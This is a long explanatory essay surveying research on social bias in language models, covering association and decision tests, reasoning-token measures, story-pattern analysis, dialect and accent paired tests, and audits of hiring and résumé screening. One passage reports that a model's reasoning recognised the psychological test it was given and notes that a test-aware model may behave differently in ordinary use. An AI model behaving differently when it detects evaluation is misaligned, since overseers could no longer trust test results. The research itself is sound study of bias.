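The score is 0 if the model gives both names the same mix of words and 1 if the split is perfectly stereotyped. In one run, GPT-4 matched each of 14 school subjects with "girl" or "boy". Five of the seven subjects it matched with "girl" were in the humanities, and five of the seven it matched with "boy" were in science or mathematics, so it scored 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another run, it put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

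One objection is that the instructions force the model to write "black" or "white" after "agony", with no option to write "neither". The model might just be completing a familiar pattern from psychology papers, and this might not affect how it treats people.

The second measure, the relative decision test, partly answers this. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, then had to assign one of them to lead a workshop on weddings and the other to lead one on management. The score is the share of decisions that follow the stereotype, with 50% as neutral. Bai and colleagues found significant bias for 19 of their 21 stereotypes across 33,600 prompts and eight models. The bias was generally weaker in decisions than in word associations. On sexual orientation, the models favoured gay people.

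GPT-4 looked much fairer when it judged one person at a time. It almost always agreed that a female student should study science (91%) or the humanities (100%). A slight preference has little effect on separate answers but can decide every comparison. If a model rates Julia 8.0 for the management workshop and Ben 8.1, it would approve either of them, but it will choose Ben whenever it must pick one. An explicit test that asks about one person at a time will therefore miss a bias that matters when somebody uses the model to rank candidates. Separate judgements are the better guide to bias in advice to a single user.

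Bai and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4's word associations predicted its decisions. Each one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. If decisions were evenly split at a score of 0, about 73% would be discriminatory at a score of 1. But the researchers put both tasks in the same prompt, so GPT-4 may have stayed consistent with what it had just written. They also acknowledge that the decisions closely mirrored the word lists. A better test would collect the associations and the decisions in separate conversations, and use a decision task designed without the word lists in mind.

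### Does extra reasoning show prejudice?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) uses the number of tokens in these steps as a counterpart to human reaction time. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort faces and words by pressing keys, and most are slower when Black faces share a key with pleasant words than when white faces do.

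In the version for models, the prompt first lists the names and words in each category. It then instructs the model either to assign men to "career" and women to "family" or to do the reverse, and gives it a single name, such as Steve. Because the instruction determines the right answer, the test measures only how much the model reasons. Lee and Lai ran ten tests of this kind on five models.

OpenAI's o3-mini used 53.33% more reasoning tokens on average when the instruction went against the usual association. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B also used more in most of the tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern for race and for gender.

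The same experiment suggests that the extra tokens may not reflect prejudice. Two of its ten tests involved no people, and all five models, including Claude, still used more tokens both when they had to link insects with pleasant words and flowers with unpleasant ones, and when they had to link weapons with pleasant words and musical instruments with unpleasant ones. *The First Impression Problem* offers a more general explanation. Its experiments indicate that a reasoning model forms a preliminary guess as soon as it receives a question, and reflects excessively when its later reasoning conflicts with that guess. For Steve, the guess may be "career", and the model may use the extra tokens to reconcile it with an instruction that requires "family".

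Unfamiliarity and stereotype are hard to separate because a learned stereotype partly consists of having seen one pairing more often than another. A control could compare "women and science" with a neutral pairing that is equally rare in the training text. If the stereotype-breaking pair still took more reasoning, rarity alone could not explain the difference. Lee and Lai did not include such a control.

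Social content does seem to matter. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that letting models reason before answering reduced their measured implicit bias by up to 91% in some settings, and that the effect differed between social and non-social tests. The refusals Lee and Lai recorded also suggest that something besides rarity is involved. Nearly all occurred in the race tests. About 85% of o3-mini's refusals came when the instruction went against the stereotype, for example by linking Black Americans with pleasant words, while about 84% of Claude's came when the instruction followed it. The two companies had probably trained their models differently on such requests.

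The refusals are arguably more worrying than the token counts. Longer reasoning that ends in the correct answer takes a little more time and money, but a model that more readily refuses to associate Black people with pleasant words produces a different output, which a user could notice. Claude's reasoning also mentioned "IAT", the initials of the psychological test, in about 16% of cases. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use, although Lee and Lai found that recognition did not explain the differences in token counts.

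### Patterns across many stories

Open-ended tests let the model write freely. Researchers often score each text with a program that rates its sentiment or toxicity. These programs have their own biases. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* warns that they tend to flag harmless mentions of minority groups and miss coded insults. They also judge each text separately, so they miss stereotypes that appear only across many texts. Every warm story about a Jewish banker would pass, even if the model seldom gave Jewish characters any other job.

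StereoTales looks for such patterns. Each prompt fixes one attribute of the main character, such as religion, and one of 36 situations, such as a job interview. The model fills in the rest in a story of about 200 words. Three language models then extract the character's other attributes, including age, income and profession. Pairing 79 attribute values with 36 situations gave 2,844 stories per model in each of ten languages, or about 650,000 across all 23 models.

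The strength of an association is its lift:

lift = P(trait, given the attribute) / P(trait)

If 5% of all characters work in finance but 20% of Jewish characters do, the lift is 4. Le Jeune and colleagues kept associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. They then asked 247 people in Britain whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype, and counted an association as harmful if the median answer was 4 or more on a five-point scale.

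Every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, alongside about 200 benign ones such as a link between old age and retirement. Some of the harmful ones were widespread:

| Attribute in the prompt | Trait that the models added | Models, out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | Works in the arts or creative industries | 23 |
| Jewish | Works in finance | 12 |
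| High income | Jewish | 10 |
| Woman | Has an administrative job | 3 |

Larger and more capable models did no better. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models, which the researchers attribute to similar training data and methods. That is plausible, since the models came from ten different companies, but the researchers did not examine the training data. Telling a model to avoid stereotypes tended to reduce the number of harmful associations, but asking it for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

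The harmful associations that a model produced depended heavily on the language of the prompt, and about half of them appeared in no more than two languages. In English, the models tended to describe Latin American immigrants as less educated, while they linked rural life to illiteracy almost entirely in languages associated with developing countries. A developer who tests only in English could miss many of the harmful associations that users in Cairo or Delhi see.

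Lift measures how concentrated a trait is, not how common it is. A trait that rises from 1% of characters to 2% has a lift of 2, even though 98% of characters don't have it. The threshold also works badly for traits that are already common, because their lift can't rise very far. If 55% of all characters were women, the lift for women among secretaries could not exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, even if every secretary were a woman. Each attribute value also appeared in only 36 of a model's stories per language, so the method could easily have missed weak associations.

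The panel that judged harm was British and 89.9% white, and it rated abstract pairs such as "Jewish" and "finance" without reading the stories. A Ukrainian or Indian panel might have flagged different pairs. Most of the researchers work for Giskard, which LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d'IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables »* (2026) describes as a specialist in AI security. Giskard sells AI testing, so it benefits from the news that every model has a problem, though it published the stories, ratings and code for others to check.

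The same 23 models also rated the associations for harm, and their ratings broadly agreed with the panel's (rank correlation 0.62). Compared with people, the models slightly overrated the harm of stereotypes about gender and slightly underrated the harm of those about education, employment and income, which were among the subjects on which they produced the most harmful associations. A developer who used a model to screen its own stories would therefore be relying on it for subjects where it tends to underrate harm.

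Bias by omission is harder to spot than an insult. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) describes University of Washington research in which six leading models wrote stories about animals and included hardly any female characters. Parents and teachers can already make personalised storybooks with products such as Google's Gemini Storybook. A parent who reads one story about a male fox has no reason to object, and would have to read dozens to see the pattern.

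### Paired tests of dialect and accent

A paired test gives a model two prompts that differ only in a sign of group membership and compares the responses. Researchers had earlier used the method on people. In the 1960s, sociolinguists played recordings of one speaker repeating the same words in different accents and asked listeners to judge the person they heard. Résumé tests change only the applicant's name.

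The comparison is difficult because a chatbot often gives different replies to the same prompt. Suppose judges rate replies for helpfulness, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between two averages, each from n replies, then has a standard error of √(2/n). With 50 replies per name, the standard error is 0.2, so a real gap of 0.14 would be hard to distinguish from random variation. Detecting that gap at the usual significance level takes roughly 400 replies per name. The names must also differ only in the trait being tested, but a name that signals race often signals age or class as well.

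Researchers can test for bias without stating anyone's group by varying the dialect of a text. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes an experiment by Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji, who wrote 260 groups of sentences. Each group expressed the same meaning in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They tested how strongly ten open-weight models associated adjectives such as "reliable" or "shady" with each writer as a possible tenant, neighbour and roommate. This produced more than half a million scores.

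Abdullah and Orji found that the models can attach different stereotypes to different dialects. Earlier comparisons of Standard American with African American English could not separate a speaker's race from the dialect's prestige. Abdullah and Orji's choice of dialects improves on this. If a model marked down Nigerian Pidgin but not Nigerian Standard English, prestige would be the more likely cause, since both suggest a Nigerian writer. If it marked down both, national or racial identity would be a better explanation.

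Orji argues that any difference between versions must come from the dialect, because the meaning is the same. This is right but incomplete, because a dialect also differs from standard English in how formal it looks in writing and how often it occurs in training text. A model might associate "reliable" with formal writing of any kind. Adding a fifth version in casual Standard American English would help separate the effect of informality from that of dialect.

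The experiment also measured the probabilities a model assigns to words rather than the decisions it makes. In Smith (2026), *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, an interview with the two researchers, Abdullah points out that the bias lies in these probabilities rather than in the model's final text, so ordinary tests of output will not catch it. This also makes the harm uncertain, because a landlord's screening tool, for example, would have to turn the probabilities into a recommendation before anyone was refused a flat.

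Similar work exists in other languages. More than 40% of people in Germany speak a regional dialect. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) distinguishes bias when a prompt names a person's dialect from bias when the person's words are in dialect, and tests for both using association and decision tasks. The distinction matters because a company can train a model to be polite about Bavarians as a group without changing how it judges a message written in Bavarian.

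Unequal service is easier to connect with harm because the user receives the worse answer directly. In an early study, *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues sent GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 messages written by native speakers of ten varieties of English. The models defaulted to standard varieties in their replies, and native speakers consistently found problems, including stereotyping, in the replies to messages in the non-standard varieties. Both models are now old, so the results are evidence of where the problem started, not of its size today.

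Models that take speech as input can also reply differently depending on the speaker's accent. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared models' replies to six English accents. In LFM2-Audio, the average helpfulness score was 0.59 points higher for the Southern British accent than for the Eastern European one. In Qwen3-Omni, the best model overall, the largest gap between accents was 0.14 points. Some gap is expected even if a model treats all accents equally, because the highest and lowest of six averages will differ a little by chance.

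Replies to different accents tied on respectfulness in 88% of direct comparisons. A user with an Eastern European accent might therefore get a polite but less useful answer and have no way of knowing that other users got better ones.

Another test in the same research found no significant difference. An AI judge picked the best and worst reply in each of 238 groups. It picked the reply for the Eastern European accent as worst 52 times and the one for the Chinese accent 45 times. Random choices would give about 40 for each accent if the accents appeared equally often. The results lean in the same direction as the helpfulness scores, but the evidence is weak.

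Results also differ between studies. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested nine speech models and found them relatively robust to speakers' demographic traits, but highly sensitive to the language of the question and the order of the answer options. The results may conflict partly because the studies used different tasks. A model choosing from a few options can understand a speaker imperfectly and still choose correctly, whereas the quality of a free reply can vary more.

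### Conversations and outcomes

All these tests use requests that researchers invented. Researchers could learn what people actually ask from logs of real conversations, but a gap between groups in those logs doesn't necessarily mean that the model treats them differently. Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of coding questions and 70% of legal questions correctly, whoever asks. A group that asks about coding 80% of the time and law 20% gets correct answers 86% of the time. A group with those proportions reversed gets them 74% of the time. The model treats both groups alike, so a paired test would rightly find no difference. The second group still gets worse service, and the remedy is to improve the legal answers.

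OpenAI addressed this problem in 2024 by running paired tests on logged conversations. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues took requests from real ChatGPT conversations, varied the user's name, and had a language model compare the replies. OpenAI reported no difference in overall quality between names associated with different genders and races, and said that less than 1% of the differences that names produced reflected harmful stereotypes.

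This result is more reassuring than that of StereoTales, but the two are compatible. StereoTales asks only for stories about people, while many people use a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet or shorten an email, where a stereotype has little room to appear. But a low rate can still affect many users. The test may also understate how much real conversations with an Ashley and a Lakisha would differ, because changing only the name leaves the user's dialect, interests and earlier messages unchanged.

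Logs also underrepresent people who get poor service, because they tend to stop using the product. Changing names cannot correct for this. If half the speakers of a dialect give up on a voice assistant after a week, the remaining half are probably those it understood best, so the logs will make the service look more equal than it was.

Outsiders can seldom repeat such work because the company holds the conversations and has good privacy reasons not to share them. They could instead resubmit public requests, such as those in WildChat, with different names. But the people who agreed to share those chats are not a random sample of users, and they may avoid the personal subjects in which bias matters most.

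Measuring harm itself means following what happens to people, as housing researchers have done with human decision-makers. In the late 1990s and soon after, American researchers telephoned landlords about advertised flats, speaking different varieties of English. As Abdullah recounts in the interview, landlords offered fewer viewings and less information to callers who sounded Black, often before asking about income or credit history. Because these paired tests recorded who was offered a viewing, they measured allocative harm and not only attitudes.

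A similar test of AI would send equally qualified applicants through a real screening system and record who advanced. In Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025), the researcher Allison Koenecke says many Fortune 100 companies use HireVue, which automatically transcribes and scores recorded job interviews. HireVue responds that it evaluates candidates only on job-related skills. To establish harm, a researcher would need to know whether transcription errors differ by accent, whether those errors lower scores, and whether the lower scores cause anyone to lose an interview. A laboratory study of speech recognition can test only the first of these.

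### How well scores predict behaviour

Bias scores can be reliable without predicting much about how models behave in use. *VIBE* (2026), a test of speech models with recordings of real speakers, repeated its accent measurements on a second set of recordings with different speakers and sentences. The models ranked in a similar order both times, with a rank correlation of 0.76. The second set had only 24 speakers, but the similar ranking is good evidence that the test measures something stable about each model.

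But the same models' bias varied widely by task. On average, accent shifted their answers about four times as much when they gave advice as when they reviewed job candidates (8.25 against 1.97 on the test's scale). A company choosing a model for an advice line therefore can't rely on how well it did at reviewing candidates.

Scores from different kinds of tests agree even less. Post-training barely changed the overall score on sentence pairs for one generation of Olmo, but greatly increased the number of women in the next generation's stories. Claude Opus 4.6 has a nearly perfect score on BBQ, yet Le Jeune and colleagues found harmful associations in every model they tested. Bai and colleagues note that earlier research had found little correlation between bias inside a model and bias in its behaviour. They found a stronger correlation in their own tests, probably because the association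 task and the decision were very similar.

No known method converts scores on these benchmarks into numbers of people harmed. Orji advises testing a model before release on the dialects its users speak. VIBE's results suggest also testing it on the task it will be used for, since a voice assistant can treat accents almost equally in one task and quite unequally in another.

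## Hiring

Hiring tests come closer to measuring allocative harm than most bias tests do, because the model's output is a decision about who gets an interview. Researchers can also compare the results with those of human employers. Economists have long tested companies by sending them pairs of invented applications. In one of the largest of these studies, published in 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 big American companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names heard back 2.1 percentage points less often than applicants with distinctively White ones. Roughly a quarter of all applications got a response, so the Black applicants received about 8 percent fewer responses.

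### Identical résumés with different names

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a similar test on 14 language models. They took 6,006 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of applicants for each, making 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and only their names differed. Each model saw one applicant at a time and had to answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

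The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 pairs. In 953 pairs it accepted only the applicant with the White name, and in 443 only the applicant with the Black name. The gap in callback rates is therefore:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

The researchers used McNemar's test, which ignores pairs with matching answers, to check whether this result was due to chance. If names made no difference, each group should win about half of the other 1,396 pairs. The test statistic is (|953 − 443| − 1)² / 1,396, or about 186, far above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the usual 5% level.

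Gao and colleagues describe this gap as larger than the human one because they compare it with 1.6 points, the same field experiment's estimate after adjusting for differences between employers and occupations. It is almost identical to the experiment's overall gap of 2.1 points. By either measure, GPT-3.5 discriminated at least as much as large American employers did.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Some of the results were:

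| Model | Callback gap in points (positive favours White names) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.16 (not significant) |

Nine of the 13 models significantly favoured Black names, though two of those results would not remain significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for sex favoured women, by up to 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku.

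These averages understate how often a name decided the outcome. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. Its gap of 3.01 points implies that about 2,180 of those pairs went to the Black name and 1,460 to the White one. So although the model favoured Black names overall, about 1,460 applicants with Black names would have got an interview under the White name in their pair. Comparing group averages hides most of these differences because they cancel out.

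The test is a limited guide to real hiring. It used a single prompt and one-word answers with no written reasoning, and many of the models are their makers' smaller, cheaper versions. An employer might well choose a cheap model to read thousands of résumés, but might also ask it for a score or an explanation.

### Older applicants and rejection by nearly every model

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested for age bias as well as race and sex bias, and compared ten open-weight models with their base versions. In each test, a model chose between two applicants for one vacancy. The researchers took job titles, degrees and skills from real online profiles in 76 occupations. They then gave one applicant a name that suggested a race and sex, and a graduation year that suggested an age under 35 or over 45.

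There were eight versions of this applicant, one for each combination of race, sex and age group. Each model judged every version 20 times, with the applicant listed first in half the runs and second in the rest. The callback rate is the share of runs in which the model chose the applicant.

On average, base models chose the older versions 2.1 points less often than the younger ones. After post-training, the gap was 5.7 points, having widened in eight of the ten models. IBM's Granite 4 had no age gap as a base model and a 10-point gap as an assistant.

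The researchers were able to examine Olmo 3 more closely because its developers publish versions from several points in post-training. The age gap grew from 5.1 to 10.1 points during training on example answers, then barely changed. That stage also brought the largest improvement in how well the model matched applicants to jobs, so developers can't simply skip it. However, one model is weak evidence about when models generally acquire the bias.

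Part of the age gap could come from what such short profiles imply. Each gives one job title and one graduation year, so a 52-year-old project estimator appears to have taken 30 years to reach a post that a 27-year-old reached in five. A model that treats this as a sign of a stalled career is still judging people by their age. A full employment history might weaken that inference, but the experiment did not include one.

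Bone and colleagues then measured systemic exclusion. They counted a version of an applicant as excluded if its callback rate was below 0.5 with at least nine of the ten models:

exclusion rate = excluded versions / all versions

For base models, the rate was 5.6%. For post-trained models, it was 17.3%.

Much of this increase could occur without any unfairness. Suppose ten employers must each choose between the same two accountants. If every employer tosses a coin, a given accountant has an 11/1,024 chance, or about 1%, of being rejected by at least nine. If every employer instead recognises the better accountant, all ten reject the weaker one, so half of the applicants are systemically excluded even though every employer made the right choice.

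Post-training made the models better at matching applicants to jobs. The fit between an applicant's title, degree and skills and the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in callback rates for base models and 16.5% for post-trained models. Bone and colleagues therefore attribute most of the extra exclusion to agreement among the models about merit. They may be right, but their measure of fit is only a similarity between words, and it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Some of the agreement could come from a shared bias toward something irrelevant, such as a famous university.

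The same profiles appeared with early and late graduation years, so merit cannot explain the difference between age groups. After post-training, 20.1% of the profiles with older candidates' graduation years were excluded, compared with 14.5% of those with younger candidates' years. Exclusion rates ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across the eight combinations of race, sex and age.

These figures do not predict how many people would be out of work, because an excluded applicant kept losing to one particular rival for one vacancy, and a real applicant would meet other rivals elsewhere. The exclusion rate also depends heavily on the task. When the models rated one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, exclusion rates were between 47% and 55% after post-training, compared with less than 1% before it. The disadvantage of older applicants was the finding that carried over to this second test.

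### Did post-training reverse the racial gap?

Gao and colleagues suggest that early models copied the labour market's bias from their pretraining data, and that alignment training (post-training aimed at better behaviour) then reversed it. They did not test any base models, and their only example of the old bias is GPT-3.5, a chatbot that had itself gone through post-training. Comparing it with its successors therefore cannot isolate the effect of post-training.

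Bone and colleagues' experiment compares each model with its own base version. Their estimates below are in percentage points. A positive number in the race columns means the model favoured Black names, and a negative number in the age columns means it disfavoured older applicants.

| Model | Race, base | Race, post-trained | Age, base | Age, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | +3 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
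| Falcon H1 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −2 |
| Gemma 3 | −7 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| GLM 4 | +4 | +3 | −6 | −13 |
| Granite 4 | −6 | +1 | 0 | −10 |
| Ministral 3 | +1 | +1 | −2 | −6 |
| Moonlight | 0 | +5 | 0 | −5 |
| Nemotron Nano 3 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Olmo 3 | +2 | 0 | −5 | −9 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −1 | +1 | −3 | −1 |

On average, post-training moved the models' choices 1.5 points towards Black names, but the shift is close to zero without Gemma 3 and Granite 4. The base versions of those two models also gave little weight to applicants' skills, so their racial gaps may be a poor guide to any system that an employer would use.

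The two studies found similar results for finished models. None of the ten post-trained models favoured White names, and neither did any of Gao and colleagues' models from 2024 or later. The studies disagree about the cause. If alignment training had reversed a bias from pretraining, most base models should favour White names, but only three of the ten did, while five favoured Black names. The explanation could still be right, because some recent base models, such as Qwen2.5, were trained partly on text that earlier assistants wrote. The effects of one generation's post-training could therefore have reached the next generation's pretraining, but neither team tested this.

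Any explanation of both results must also account for Yahia and colleagues' finding that Olmo 2's overall stereotype score was the same before and after post-training. That score came from the probabilities of paired sentences, whereas a hiring test records decisions, which can change while the model's underlying bias stays the same.

Suppose a model deciding whom to interview always gives "yes" a probability one percentage point higher under a White name than under a Black one, and outputs whichever answer is more probable. If an applicant's probability of "yes" is 50.5% under the White name and 49.5% under the Black one, the applicant gets the interview only under the White name. If later training makes the model more likely to say yes, the same applicant's probabilities might be 80.5% and 79.5%, and the applicant would get the interview under both names. The decisions would no longer differ,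 but the one-point difference in probability would remain.

The studies also tested different models. Yahia and colleagues tested models with at most 13 billion weights, Bone and colleagues tested open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion, and Gao and colleagues included commercial models whose base versions aren't available to outsiders. Running both kinds of test on the same saved versions of one model would show whether the decisions follow the probabilities. For now, the evidence that post-training worsened bias against older applicants is much stronger than the evidence that it reversed bias against Black applicants.

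### Whether models choose the better applicant

A model can treat every group equally and still choose badly. To test for this, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built pairs of résumés with a known right answer. They started from 186 job advertisements and used two language models to write résumés that met every requirement. They then made weaker versions by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding preferred ones. The models under test could pick either applicant or decline to choose. The table gives the share of pairs in which they picked the stronger one, as a range where the result depended on which model had written the résumés:

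| Model | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

Small differences matter because many applicants for a popular job have nearly the same qualifications. Most of the errors were refusals to choose, and an employer could pass those cases to a human recruiter. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, choosing the weaker applicant in 65% of its errors. It also had the largest racial gap in Gao and colleagues' test. A model that can't identify the better applicant may be more easily influenced by a name, but one model is not enough to establish this.

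When two applicants were equally qualified, the right response was to decline to choose. Many models picked one anyway and sometimes justified the choice with a difference that did not exist, such as better formatting. When required to choose between equals, models tended to select White men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. Castleman and colleagues suspect over-correction during post-training but, like Gao and colleagues, did not compare the models with their base versions.

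These scores probably overstate the models' accuracy. On anonymised résumés that real people had posted on Reddit, the models chose correctly 9 percentage points less often on average. But the strongest models tested are more than a year old, so current ones may do better.

### Pay and the order of the pile

*Can AI Judge You?*, a November 2026 audit by Roy, Majumdar and Deb, tested four newer open-weight models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. The researchers gave some applicants surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which India's constitution protects, and gave others different surnames. The type of surname had no statistically significant effect on scores or shortlisting.

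Individual applicants could still receive very different scores. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same résumé 55 out of 100 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Roy and colleagues picked out such cases afterwards and found gaps in both directions, so these examples indicate unstable scoring rather than bias against one group.

The order of the résumés had a much clearer effect. All four models chose the stronger of two applicants significantly more often when that applicant came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the stronger applicant came first, these two models picked them less than half the time. Bone and colleagues avoided this problem by running every comparison in both orders, but an employer who wants to save money may run each one only once.

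An order effect could become a social bias if the software lists applicants alphabetically and surnames in one group tend to start with earlier letters. Even if it doesn't, some applicants lose interviews merely because of where they appear in the list.

The form of the question also mattered. After Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, the average score MiniMax-M3 gave it fell from 72.0 to 59.5. But the model still shortlisted the applicant every time when asked only whether to do so.

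In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary for each version. Each model played two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert with training in fairness. In all ten combinations of model and role, male versions got higher average salary estimates than female versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year.

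The male and female versions also differed in wording. The male versions used descriptions such as "decisive" and the female versions used ones such as "empathetic", because people often write about men and women this way. To separate the effects of wording and gender, the researchers swapped the descriptions on 300 résumés and repeated the test with four of the models. Male-style wording raised the salary estimate in every case, by 1.0% to 2.9%. With the wording held constant, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the ordinary recruiter's estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% in three models and had no significant effect in GPT-4o mini. In the role of the senior expert, only one of the four models still estimated a significantly higher salary for the résumés with a man's name.

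A model can favor women in one hiring decision and men in another. In Gao and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V3.1 offered interviews to women 2.12 percentage points more often than to men. In Keita and colleagues' test, a DeepSeek model, which may be a different version, estimated pay 1.47% higher for a man's name when prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter. An employer who used a model with both biases could interview more women and then offer them less. An audit of the interview stage alone would find the bias against men but miss the lower pay for women.

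### A screening tool in real use

All of these tests used invented applications or requests that no employer had made. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) instead uses records of real decisions from pymetrics, a company whose software screened applicants for 156 employers. The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people between December 2018 and December 2022.

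The pymetrics software was an older kind of scoring system, not a generative model. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each job, the company trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from a random sample of other players. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5. Like the admissions program at St George's, it learned from people the institution had already chosen.

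American regulators judge hiring tools by the four-fifths rule. They may investigate when one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most-selected group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the rule.

Pooling results can hide a failure in particular jobs. Suppose a call centre and a bank each receive 100 Black and 100 White applicants. The call centre's model recommends 70 Black and 60 White applicants, while the bank's recommends 45 and 60. The pooled rates are 57.5% and 60%, a ratio of 0.96, but the ratio at the bank alone is 0.75. The call centre's higher rate for Black applicants does not help those who want to work at the bank.

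Bommasani and colleagues therefore applied the rule to each position separately. About 10.6% of the positions they could test failed it for Black applicants, and these received 25.9% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions failed, and these received 14.7% of applications from Asian people. If Black and Asian applicants to those positions had been recommended at the rate of the most-selected group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward. Of all Black applicants, 30.7% applied to at least one position that failed the rule for Black applicants. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives this figure as 26%, which is the share of applications.

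The failures occurred even though the games included no questions about race and pymetrics tried to remove disparities from each model before using it. New York City's law on hiring software requires a bias audit, but the city's guidance lets auditors use data pooled from many employers, which could hide failures like these.

The researchers also used the records to test for systemic exclusion among real applicants. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any. The software rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if rejections were independent, only about one person in 6,000 would be rejected for all ten (0.418¹⁰). This rough figure ignores differences between jobs, but the researchers' own calculation, which used each position's rejection rate, was also well below the observed rate.

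Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so someone who played badly on one tired evening would carry those results into every application for most of a year. Also, 42 of the models served more than one employer, so some people who applied to two companies got the same result from both.

Correlated rejections do not prove that the software is at fault, since ten careful human recruiters would also tend to reject the same weak applicants. Bommasani and colleagues respond with data from Kline, Rose and Walters' field experiment, in which rejections by different employers were close to independent. But the invented applicants in that experiment were designed to be about equally appealing, which removed most of the reason for employers to agree. The comparison would be more convincing with real applicants of varied ability.

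The researchers also had pymetrics score about 940 applicants with 495 of its models. Even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 of them. Because nobody applies for every job, the researchers then simulated people applying for a range of plausible ones. It took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for every job below one in a thousand, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. The typical harm was therefore a longer and more discouraging search rather than permanent exclusion from work.

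The study doesn't directly address chatbots that read résumés. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many agencies and smaller companies already use general-purpose models for this without adapting them, but they found no reliable statistics. Good records of what happened to applicants screened this way would be more useful than another simulation.

### When a recruiter has the last word

Having a person make the final decision, as employers often say they do, protects applicants from biased software only if that person notices bad advice. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI*, an experiment on résumé screening. As Roy and colleagues summarise it, biased recommendations from language models altered the decisions of the people who reviewed them. A biased model can therefore bias the decision of a recruiter who would have chosen fairly alone.

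Many applicants never reach a recruiter. Positions in the pymetrics data drew 2,404 applications on average. Reading them at one minute each would take 40 hours, so a hiring manager was unlikely to look at anyone the software had not recommended. Recruiters who see only the recommended applicants cannot tell which good ones are missing.

When there are fewer applications, recruiters do overrule the software's ranking. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier research in which applicants ranked in the bottom half made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time. But overruling the software doesn't correct its bias unless recruiters reinstate the people who were rejected because of that bias. Suppose a model rejects 40% of younger applicants and 60% of equally qualified older ones, and a recruiter reinstates a quarter of the rejected applicants at random. The rejection rates fall to 30% and 45%, which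 narrows the gap only from 20 points to 15.

The model's written explanation may not help the recruiter either. A manager who reads that one applicant's résumé was better formatted has no reason to suspect that the two résumés were equivalent. In Keita and colleagues' test, the recommendations tended to describe the female versions as warmer and the male versions as more assertive, largely because the models repeated the résumés' wording. A reader who treats such a recommendation as an independent opinion counts the same stereotype twice.

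### The Workday case

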